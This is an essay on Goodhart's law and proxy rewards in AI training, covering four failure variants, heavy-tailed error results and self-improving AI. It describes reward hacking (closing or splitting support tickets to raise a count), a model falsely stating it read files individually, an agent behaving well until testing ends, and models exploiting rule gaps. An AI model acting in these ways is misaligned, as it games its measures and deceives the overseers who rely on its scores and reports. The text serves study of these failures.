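# Goodhart's law and proxy data in AI training, and whether self-improving AI can escape them

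## What Goodhart's law says and why AI is trained on proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people or machines try to raise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in 1975, about monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to schools, policing and artificial intelligence. It matters for AI because developers can seldom train a system on what they want. They train it on a proxy, something they can count or record, and hope that the proxy continues to match what they want.

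Suppose a company trains an AI system to run its customer-support department. The company wants to solve customers' problems at a reasonable cost and still have those customers next year. It can't measure that directly at the end of each day, but it can count closed tickets, so it scores the system on that count. At first this works fairly well. A department that closes almost no tickets is probably helping almost nobody, and a system that learns to answer promptly closes more tickets while serving customers better. Once the easy gains run out, the system can still raise its score by closing a ticket when the customer is slow to reply, splitting one complaint into three, or sending a plausible answer that ends the conversation without fixing the fault. The system can learn to do this without malice, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

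The case is invented, but the same thing has happened in offices staffed by people. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, reports that when managers of an employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. Staff who were judged by the number of people they placed in jobs, which sounds like a better measure, concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service.

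### How developers train a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They gather an enormous body of writing and adjust the model's internal numbers so that, given the start of a passage, it assigns a high probability to the word or word-fragment that comes next. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the word or fragment that did come next and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula does not measure usefulness. How well skill at prediction transfers to running a support department depends on what the writing contains. It includes many manuals, forum complaints and management books, but what happened inside a department (who got a refund, which complaint went to an engineer, whether the customer was still there six months later) is mostly kept in private databases, if it was recorded at all.

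Developers next train the model to imitate demonstrations. They pay people to write good responses, or select good transcripts, and train the model to predict this text in the same way. The demonstrator's answer is a proxy for the best answer. For example, someone who writes an ideal reply to an imaginary angry customer never finds out whether it would have resolved the complaint.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score may record whether the code passes a set of tests. For conversation, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the score. Much of this training takes place in RL environments, which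 are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. For example, a mock helpdesk with simulated customers could use the number of closed tickets as the score.

Proxies enter training as rewards or as data. A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the goal, like the ticket count. Proxy data are training data that stand in for a record of the task itself, like a shelf of books on customer service. The two need different remedies. With a proxy reward, the system practices something slightly wrong, and more practice can make the result worse. With proxy data, the data may not show the skill the task requires, and more training on the same data won't teach it. Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law concerns only proxy rewards, but when a score is used to select training data, errors in the score affect the data too.

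### From monetary policy to a general law

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when British officials were arguing over whether the demand for money was predictable. If households and firms hold money in some stable relation to incomes, prices and interest rates, a central bank can hope to influence spending by controlling the amount of money. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank assigned him to estimate this relation. It looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure, M3, which includes deposits that earn interest. The Bank took M3 as its main gauge. In 1971, partly because of this work, it lifted its ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up the cartel they had used to fix their interest rates.

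*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England research paper by Hacche, fitted equations for M1 and M3 to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 equation's predictions were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those they were off by more than twice the equation's standard error. The M1 equation missed by that much in only two quarters.

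*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) bases its explanation on the gap between the interest banks charged on loans and the interest they paid on deposits. Under the cartel this gap had never moved, so past data could not show that it mattered. Once the banks began to compete, they bid for deposits and kept loans cheap, and at times in 1972 and 1973 the gap turned negative. A firm could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which increased M3 but had almost no effect on the real economy. In one half-year of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%.

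Goodhart noticed that demand-for-money equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the failure was nearly always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. He turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, the joke appears in the paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart's law, he wrote, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In his short account *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

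He is right to be modest, because the British episode is a messy example of the law. The end of the cartel did much to break the link between M3 and spending, and presumably would have done so even if the Bank had never looked at M3. The pattern across countries is better evidence. Still, the British episode clearly shows how a regularity can fail. The link held while a background condition stayed fixed, and nobody could have learned from the record that it depended on that condition.

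The best-known version came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) traces the idea to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. In the surrounding passage, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces, Strathern argues that the more everybody expects good examination results, the less well the results distinguish one candidate from another.

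Her sentence is broader than Goodhart's, perhaps too broad. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that Goodhart was describing a statistical regularity, which is a relation between two things, and did not object to targets as such. A thermostat measures and targets the same temperature, and its reading stays accurate. In a campaign against smallpox, the number of infections is both the target and an excellent measure of progress. On Davies's account, the trouble starts when people target something they merely believe is related to what they care about. That seems correct, but health officials see only reported infections, and a district under pressure to show success can report fewer. Similarly, a company that scored its AI on problems solved would still need a person or a system to judge which problems were solved.

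Campbell's law says that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Campbell's example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes that a force solves) illustrates both effects. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also distort justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, in the opinion of the researcher who studied the practice, some that he had not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but conceded that it was mostly anecdotal.

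The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, has the most theory behind it. Economists estimate relations from past data and use them to forecast what a new policy will do. But the data reflect choices people made under the old policy. When the policy changes, people choose differently, so the estimated relation changes too, even if nobody cheats. The standard example is the historical association between inflation and unemployment, which governments mistook for a trade-off they could exploit. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the critique and is rather more general, because authorities that set a target also gain a motive to show they have hit it, and may ignore manipulation of the result by the people they regulate.

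### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas were all describing people who respond to a policy. An AI system in training need not understand that anyone is measuring it, so a definition that covers AI can't depend on motives. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give such a definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Suppose a system has a set S of possible states. The goal G assigns each state s a number, G(s), for how good it really is. The people in charge cannot observe G, so they rely on a proxy M, which assigns each state a number, M(s). In the simplest case, they accept only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

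For the support department, s is a way of running the department for a month, M(s) is the number of tickets closed, and G(s) is what the month was worth to the company. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process selects for high M. A threshold that half of all past managers would have met applies little pressure, while one beyond anything a human manager ever reached applies a lot and pushes the department into states where nobody has checked whether M and G are still correlated. Reinforcement learning has no explicit threshold, but training for longer, or choosing the best of a larger number of attempts, has much the same effect as raising one.

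Under this definition, the goal G may keep rising, but more slowly than M, or it may level off or fall. Over-optimisation begins only when optimising M further no longer improves G.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and wrongly learned goals

Several other training failures resemble Goodhart's law. One is overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training sample and then does badly on new examples of the same kind. A support system that had memorised the quirks of last year's tickets would struggle with this year's. More data usually helps, and a test on unseen tickets reveals the problem. Neither helps with a bad proxy, because a system trained to close tickets closes unseen ones as quickly as old ones, and a test that counts closed tickets records this as success. One can describe overfitting in Goodhart's terms, with the training score as a proxy for the score on new examples,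 but the remedies differ enough that it is useful to keep the names separate.

A trained system is reward hacking when it scores well by means that do not serve the goal, such as by splitting one complaint into three. Reward hacking is a common cause of Goodhart effects, but they can arise without it. If a manager gives five hundred versions of the support system a noisy test and keeps the top scorer, the winner will on average be worse than its score suggests, even if no version exploited the test, because luck helped put it on top.

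A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the company checks every case thoroughly and rewards only problems that are really solved, but every satisfied customer in training also thanks the system, the system may learn to elicit thanks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can be distinguished from a faulty reward by running the bad behaviour through the scoring procedure. If the behaviour scores well, the reward was at fault. If it scores badly, the reward was sound, but training never included a case where the system solved the problem without being thanked, or was thanked without solving it.

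### What exactly goes wrong when people pursue a metric

Every metric leaves something out, so an omission alone is not much of an objection to any particular metric. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified metric replaces a person's richer values, and he locates the harm in the distortion of those values. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth agrees that something goes wrong but doubts that Nguyen has identified the problem. Proxies also have advantages, since people can act on them when the real value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

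His answer builds on a model by the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world consists of several features, and the true value of a state depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Providing any feature takes resources, which are limited. So if the process settles on a state where the proxy is at its maximum, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. If any resources were still going to an omitted feature, moving them would raise the proxy further.

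Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example there are two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Someone who maximises x alone ends with y = 0 and a total of about 4.25, which is a loss if they started at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but a small gain if they started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4. Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every attainable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the current one. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

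It very plausibly holds for the support department. If nobody took any care over whether problems were solved, the service would be worse than today's mediocre one, however many tickets the system closed. But the theorem establishes only that harm comes eventually, not how soon. A proxy could do good for a long time first, and a company that stopped in time might never see the harm. The result also assumes that the omitted features use up resources. If solving problems took no resources beyond those needed to close tickets, optimising for closed tickets would not displace it. Neth still expects AI to be more exposed than most human uses of metrics, because developers often apply a great deal of optimisation pressure in training and a single system may then operate on a planetary scale.

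### Self-improving AI

Optimisation pressure might be greatest if AI systems took over the job of improving AI. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems doing AI research would make AI progress accelerate with no increase in computing hardware. In a data-driven singularity, runaway progress would come from AI systems producing, selecting and learning from their own training data. In either case, the systems would have to judge their own improvement largely by tests and scores. If they worked isolated in a data centre, they would not see how their successors did at real work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that such systems would get better at their own tests without getting better at, for example, managing a large company. People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that better tests, faster learning or good simulations would close this gap. The question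 is whether proxies set a hard limit on what self-improving AI can become or only slow it down.

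## Four ways a proxy fails when it is optimised

A company whose support system closes thousands of tickets while its customers leave needs to know why the count was misleading, because longer tests, experiments and rewritten contracts are each useless against some failures. In 2017 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms for such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later added formulas and subtypes. Regressional and extremal failures can happen when someone only selects the highest-scoring option from those that already exist. A causal failure requires someone to act on the world to raise the score, and an adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals.

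### Regressional: selecting for the score also selects for luck

Suppose the company tries many versions of its support system for a month each and keeps the one that closes the most tickets. The winner of a noisy test like this has usually been lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its worth. Here M = G + N, where N is random noise, such as the effect of an easy month of complaints. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to G.

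Let G and N each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then M has variance 2, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 versions scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. To find what that version is worth, one needs the expected goal for a given score, for which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula. With both means at zero it reduces to

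E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)).

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's expected G is half its score, or about 2.3. The same arithmetic works for other numbers of candidates:

| Versions tested | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected value of the truly best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

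The gap between score and value widens as the company tests more versions, but the value also keeps rising. An extra point of M is worth half a point of G at the top of the range, just as it is in the middle. It is reasonable to doubt that this is Goodhart's law, since the value has not collapsed. A company that faced only this problem should still pick the top scorer, but expect its value to be lower than its score. However, the outcome depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, G can fall as M rises among the top scores.

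*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, suggests correcting for luck with a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with what people know about typical candidates. In the example above, this halves every score. The company is no longer disappointed, but it still chooses the same version because the ranking hasn't changed. Sometimes the correction changes the ranking. Suppose G is standard normal and an accounting fault adds or subtracts exactly 10, with even odds. If one version scores 11 and another scores −8, the company should choose the one that scores −8, because its G is almost certainly 2, while the other's is almost certainly 1.

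Better measurement also helps. If the company averages four independent months for each version, the variance of the noise falls to a quarter. The best of 1,000 then scores about 3.6 and has an expected G of about 2.9, close to the 3.2 that perfect knowledge would give. But the errors must be independent. If every test month leaves out the same kind of complaint, averaging more months won't correct the omission.

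### Extremal: the score leaves the range where anyone checked it

An extremal failure, which can take two forms, occurs when optimisation pushes a system into states unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal.

In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the proxy oversimplifies the truth. The proxy M(s) equals the true value G(s) plus an error E(s), which is small in the states people have seen and larger elsewhere. Suppose that closing x tickets an hour is worth x − 0.02x², because hurried replies cause mistakes, and that no employee has ever closed more than five an hour. Five tickets are worth 4.5, so the ticket count looks like an excellent measure. But an AI system can work much faster. The value peaks at 12.5 when it closes 25 tickets an hour and falls to zero at 50, even though the count keeps rising.

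The other form is a change of regime, in which a different rule applies beyond some point a:

G = M + b when M ≤ a, and G = M + c when M > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can stand. The support department might reach a similar limit when so many customers have had a complaint closed unsolved that newspapers report it, and people who never had a problem leave as well. Even a formula that fit the quieter months perfectly could not be used to predict where that limit lies.

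More data from the same range helps to detect only one of the two forms. In the ticket example, the bend is already present, though faint, below five tickets an hour. Suppose the company could measure the value of each hour of work with a random error of standard deviation 1. A hundred hours, spread evenly between zero and five tickets, would not reveal the bend, but ten thousand would if someone fitted a curve. Ten million hours with ticket counts below a would be no more use than a hundred for predicting a change of regime. For that, the company needs observations from beyond a, or some understanding of why customers leave.

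It could also optimise less hard. *Embedded Agency* describes a method for this called quantilization. Developers start with a collection of actions that they trust on average, such as the ways experienced managers have run support departments. They rank these actions by the proxy and choose one at random from the top fraction f. If the proxy's average error over the whole collection is at most c, it overstates the value of the chosen action by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all of the error is in the fraction they kept. With c = 0.1, keeping the top tenth limits the average overstatement to 1, and keeping the top hundredth limits it to 10.

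This guarantee is attractive, but somebody has to know c. A developer who lowers f will also usually see better results until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. *Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizing system has no special reason to build successors that quantilize, which is a problem for self-improving AI.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that should be avoidable. That seems right when the failure comes from an oversimplified model, and right for regressional failure in the sense that nobody has to believe an inflated score. The claim is too strong for changes of regime, because people can't stop short of a boundary they don't know about.

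### Causal: an intervention breaks the link

So far the company has only chosen among versions that already exist. Training changes the system to raise its score. A causal failure occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the intervention itself breaks the proxy's link with the goal. *Embedded Agency* compares this mistake to carrying an umbrella in the hope of making it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal failure.

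One failure involves a cause shared by the goal and the proxy. Suppose that good software helps staff both to solve problems (the goal, G) and to close tickets (the proxy, M). Let G = X + N₁ and M = X + N₂, where X is the quality of the software, N₁ and N₂ are noise, and all three are independent with variance 1. Across many departments, G and M then have a correlation of 0.5. If the company gives every department the best software available, both G and M rise, but X no longer varies, so the correlation drops to zero. Managers who keep rewarding the departments that close the most tickets are then rewarding N₂, which is unrelated to how many problems a department solves.

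In another case, the goal affects the measure through an intermediary. Customers stop writing once their problem is solved, and the software closes any ticket after three days of silence, so the chain runs G → X → M, where X is silence. If the AI system learns to send its replies from an address that accepts no answers, every customer falls silent, and the count of closed tickets rises whether or not their problems were solved.

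The crudest form is manipulation of the metric, where the system marks tickets as closed in the database and changes nothing else.

These failures can occur even when the model was correct at first. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The windmills then slow the wind, which makes the model wrong.

The company cannot fix a causal failure by collecting more passive records. If G and M are normally distributed, the same correlation could arise because solving problems closes tickets, because closing tickets solves problems, or because good software does both. To distinguish these explanations, the company could run an experiment in which it uses the no-reply address for a random half of its customers and later asks both halves whether their problems went away. This requires it to measure G, at least in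 a sample. It could instead choose among finished versions without altering any of them to raise the count, but the same wrong beliefs may then produce a regressional or extremal failure.

### Adversarial: somebody else has a stake in the score

In the adversarial variant, the proxy fails because of an agent whose goals differ from those of the people using the proxy. The agent may exploit a metric that others rely on. Suppose a contractor offers the company several versions of the support system and earns a commission whenever the system sells a customer a warranty. The company's score is M = G + X, where X is the part of the score unrelated to value, such as tickets closed because the customer was slow to reply. Let W be how hard a version pushes warranties. The contractor knows that the company will buy the version with the highest score, and so offers versions in which the product W ×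 X is large.

This method sells warranties because the company selects for high M, which favours high X, and among the contractor's offers a high X comes with a high W. Across all possible versions, W × X has no correlation with W if X averages zero and is independent of W. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this case as the closest to Campbell's law.

The people in charge can also create the problem by paying an agent to raise the metric. The agent's goal changes from G_A to G_A + M, and the agent looks for a cause of M that had previously been constant. Support staff who get a bonus for each closed ticket could file complaints themselves and close them. Nobody had a reason to do this before the bonus, so the company's records contain no warning. Staff might also take the milder step of picking the easiest tickets, much as Campbell's employment office favoured the applicants who were easiest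 to place.

Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India that is probably untrue. In the story, officials offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the officials found out and stopped paying. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the allegation to a newspaper report of September 1873. The Madras government had been paying for dead venomous snakes, and the monthly total had grown from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later. The government then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras, apparently because of the cost. The newspaper added that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the money, but said there was no shortage of wild ones.

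In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage people to breed snakes, but it cited no cases. Naturalists it consulted ten years later thought breeding highly improbable, and suggested that the rumour arose because people who found snakes' eggs kept them until they hatched. The society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It exists partly to protect snakes, and an absence of records can't prove that nobody ever bred one, but the story is still weak evidence. Campbell's police officers, who recorded complaints only after solving them, are a better example of the same mechanism.

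Records from before an incentive existed cannot show how people will respond to it. Later records reveal the tricks people have tried, but they may have others. *Embedded Agency* adds that an adversary has good reason to behave well until testing is over, and if it does, a clean test result is little evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The company has to change the situation. It could stop paying staff by the ticket, keep its measure secret, or pay for something harder to fake, such as customer renewals. A clever enough opponent could get round any of these. The problem gets worse when several AI systems interact. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) adds coordination failures and systems that falsify or filter one another's inputs.

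### Pleasing the grader, and leaked benchmarks

Many failures in AI training don't fit neatly under one heading. Suppose the company has a second model score each reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how models trained this way learn to look good without meeting the real objective. It is hard to say which of the four variants this is.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) classes as regressional a failure in which a model writes that it will read each file individually, then processes them all in one batch. The grader sees only the text, which is the same either way, and nine human raters could not reliably tell which the model had done. Gao and colleagues discuss a grader that has learned from its training data that longer answers are better. If this was true of the answers in that data but is not true of very long ones, the failure is extremal. If long answers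 were better only because well-informed people had more to say, a model that pads its answers produces a causal failure. A padded answer could easily be both.

The labels help the company decide what to do next. If the grader makes random mistakes, the company can average the scores of several independent graders. If the replies have drifted away from anything the grader learned to judge, people can judge some of the new replies and the company can retrain the grader on those judgments. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that repeated retraining of this kind reduces the extremal part of the loss and leaves the regressional part unchanged. In the case of the files, the grader needs a log of what the model did, because the text doesn't contain the answer and judging more of it would not help.

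A leaked benchmark is a different kind of hard case, because it can resemble each of the four failures. Developers want a model that can answer new questions, but they test it on a fixed list, and the list turns up in the training data with its answers. The result is a clear example of overfitting. Training on the answers raises M directly, so even an accidental leak most resembles manipulation of the metric. When a developer picks the best of several models without knowing which of them saw the answers, the leak acts like noise, and the failure is regressional. If somebody leaked the list to look good, the failure is adversarial. The regime can also change at very high scores. On a test where 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly scores about 95%, and a much higher score suggests that a model has seen the official answers. A new list of unseen questions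 exposes the failure in all of these cases, although someone who leaked the old list on purpose can leak the new one too.

### Overlaps, and whether an adversary needs goals

The variants overlap partly because Manheim and Garrabrant define the regressional, extremal and causal variants by how the link between proxy and goal fails, but the adversarial variant by who makes it fail. An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation pressure increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This is only a rule of thumb, but if it is even approximately right, a proxy can pass every check at low pressure and still fail later for a reason the checks could not have revealed.

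The adversarial variant by definition involves an agent with goals, but much of the damage people associate with it occurs without one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and does not depend on what the optimiser intends. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies language models that, without being told to, learn to exploit gaps in regulations during reinforcement learning because this earns more reward. A support system that learns to split complaints in two also learns this without being told to, and its behaviour can be described as a causal or extremal failure.

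Whether a model has goals of its own still affects what developers should expect. If it has none, training can reinforce only the tricks that happened to earn reward. An agent that understands the test and wants something else can behave perfectly throughout training and then use a trick that was never rewarded. *Embedded Agency* argues that developers could select such an agent by accident, because a powerful enough search through a rich enough space of programs will find some that pursue their own goals. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

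### Which failures more data can cure

Whether more data will help depends on why the old data misled people. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz separates three reasons. The learner may have had the wrong picture from the start, the world may have changed since, or the learner's own action may have changed it. More data of the old kind can help only in the first case. Mateusz also claims that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causes and effects. This seems to conflict with the best-of-1,000 example, where a company that understands everything about the test still ends up with 2.3 and not 3.2. Mateusz can reply that this is not a failure, since the company had no better choice, but then most regressional cases no longer count as examples of Goodhart's law.

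Applied to the four variants, the distinction gives roughly these answers:

| Variant | Would more data of the same kind help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes, if the errors are independent | Correcting scores for expected luck |
| Extremal: oversimplified model | Often, if the data record the goal as well as the proxy | Data from more extreme states |
| Extremal: change of regime | No | Data from beyond the break, or optimising less hard |
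| Causal | No | Experiments that measure the goal |
| Adversarial | Only against tricks already in use | Changing the incentive or the agent's goals |

AI systems in an isolated data centre could rerun their own tests almost without limit, which would deal with random error, and could experiment on anything inside the data centre. But they could not run experiments on people outside it to learn how customers behave once an AI system closes fifty tickets an hour, or what employees do when their bonus depends on its reports. Reed's argument therefore has little force where the problem is random error, but much more where success depends on conditions nobody has observed or on people who react, unless the AI systems can work out those reactions from what they already know.

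## When more optimisation helps, stops helping or does harm

The company that tested 1,000 versions of its support system was right to choose the top scorer, even though luck had inflated the score. Whether that choice is right in other cases depends on the kind of error in the score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang work out which kinds of error make it right, using a simple model, M = G + error, where M is the measure, G is the goal and the error is unrelated to G.

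### Why rare, large errors matter most

The result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people are many thousands of times richer than average. Formally, an error is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Normal and exponential errors are light-tailed. Power-law errors, for which doubling x always divides P(error > x) by the same factor, are heavy-tailed.

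Suppose the company compares a mediocre version, with G = 0, and a good one, with G = 1, and keeps any version that scores above a bar. The table shows how many times more likely the good version is than the mediocre one to clear the bar. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
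|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normally distributed errors, passing a higher threshold is stronger evidence of quality. With exponential errors, raising the threshold doesn't change the strength of the evidence. With power-law errors, raising it weakens the evidence, because almost every version that passes a very high threshold does so because of an enormous error, and mediocre versions are nearly as likely as good ones to have such an error.

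### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G within the selected group falls towards zero, but very slowly. The goal itself keeps rising. If G and the error are both standard normal, as in the best-of-1,000 example, the figures are:

| Versions kept | Correlation of M and G among them | Their average G |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
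| Top half | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| Top one in a million | 0.19 | 3.5 |

The correlation falls because the surviving versions all have similar scores, so differences in score explain less of the variation in quality. A company that watched only this correlation would stop selecting too early. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign Goodhart. The proxy becomes less informative, but optimising it still moves the goal towards its maximum.

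In weak Goodhart, further optimisation neither helps nor does harm. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1. If the company keeps only scores above 1, about the top 10%, the average G is 0.90. Raising the cutoff further leaves that average unchanged.

In strong Goodhart, further optimisation lowers the goal. Keep the same even spread of G, but let the error follow a power law in which P(error > x) falls in proportion to x^(−2.5), and let M and G have an overall correlation of 0.9:

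| Versions kept | Their average G |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

With still harder selection, the average returns to 0.50 but never falls below it, so in the limit the company does no worse than if it had picked a version at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call this "weak", because they reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. The 2024 definition is more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether to stop optimising.

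A heavy-tailed error does no lasting damage if the goal has an even heavier tail. When both follow power laws and very good versions are more common than very large errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers rises towards 1. Log-normal errors also have heavy tails, but lighter than a power law's. For these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises again as optimisation increases, but they have not proved this.

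As a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, they also warn against keeping a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top 49%. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are a useful warning against selecting hard just because the correlation is high, but they are too rough to use as limits. In the power-law example above, the correlation is 0.9, yet the average goal value peaks when selecting around the top 10%. A company that stopped at the top 49% would have got 0.75 instead of 0.90.

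### When the error depends on the goal

So far we have assumed that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is often unrealistic. For example, a support system that gives bad answers may also be more likely to close tickets without asking. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If G and the error are jointly normal, dependence between them changes little. The expected goal is linear in the score, with slope Cov(G, M)/Var(M), so harder selection keeps helping as long as M and G were positively correlated before selection.

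With heavy tails, dependence between the error and G can be much worse. In their other example, the largest errors tend to occur where G is small. As the company raises the bar, the expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an extreme error is then a surer sign of a very low G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the expected goal falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of G, but their tails are thicker for worse versions.

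Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which G is standard normal and the proxy equals G, except when G is between −1 and 1, when the proxy adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 then almost always belongs to a middling version with a large positive error, because only about one version in a billion has a G above 6. No amount of selection can raise the expected G above 1. If the error were independent of G, more selection would raise the expected G without limit.

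El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user comes to like whatever it shows. The proxy underestimates how quickly the user's taste shifts. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The best version had a goal value of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had only 986. They don't present this toy model as evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that a high correlation across all versions can be almost useless for predicting how well the version a developer would choose by proxy score meets the goal.

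### Why a penalty for drifting can fail

Developers who train a language model on predicted human ratings usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The hope is that the predictions are accurate for outputs like those the starting model already produces. The usual penalty is the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to output x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some trained model has an average score as high as one likes and a penalty as close to zero as one likes.

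A model can raise its average score for little penalty by producing outputs with extremely high scores, but only rarely. Suppose the starting model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that a score above 1,000 is a one-in-a-billion event. A model that raises this probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average score for a penalty of 0.15. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 gives the same 15-point gain for a penalty of only about 0.0003. If scores were exponentially distributed instead, raising the probabilities of passing these two thresholds to the same levels would gain about 10 points in each case, for a penalty of about 10, so the higher threshold would have no advantage.

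If the high scores are due to errors, the expected value of the goal hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that the trained model is no better than the starting model, and the model need not be dangerous. They also prove that if the goal and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises the expected value of the goal without limit.

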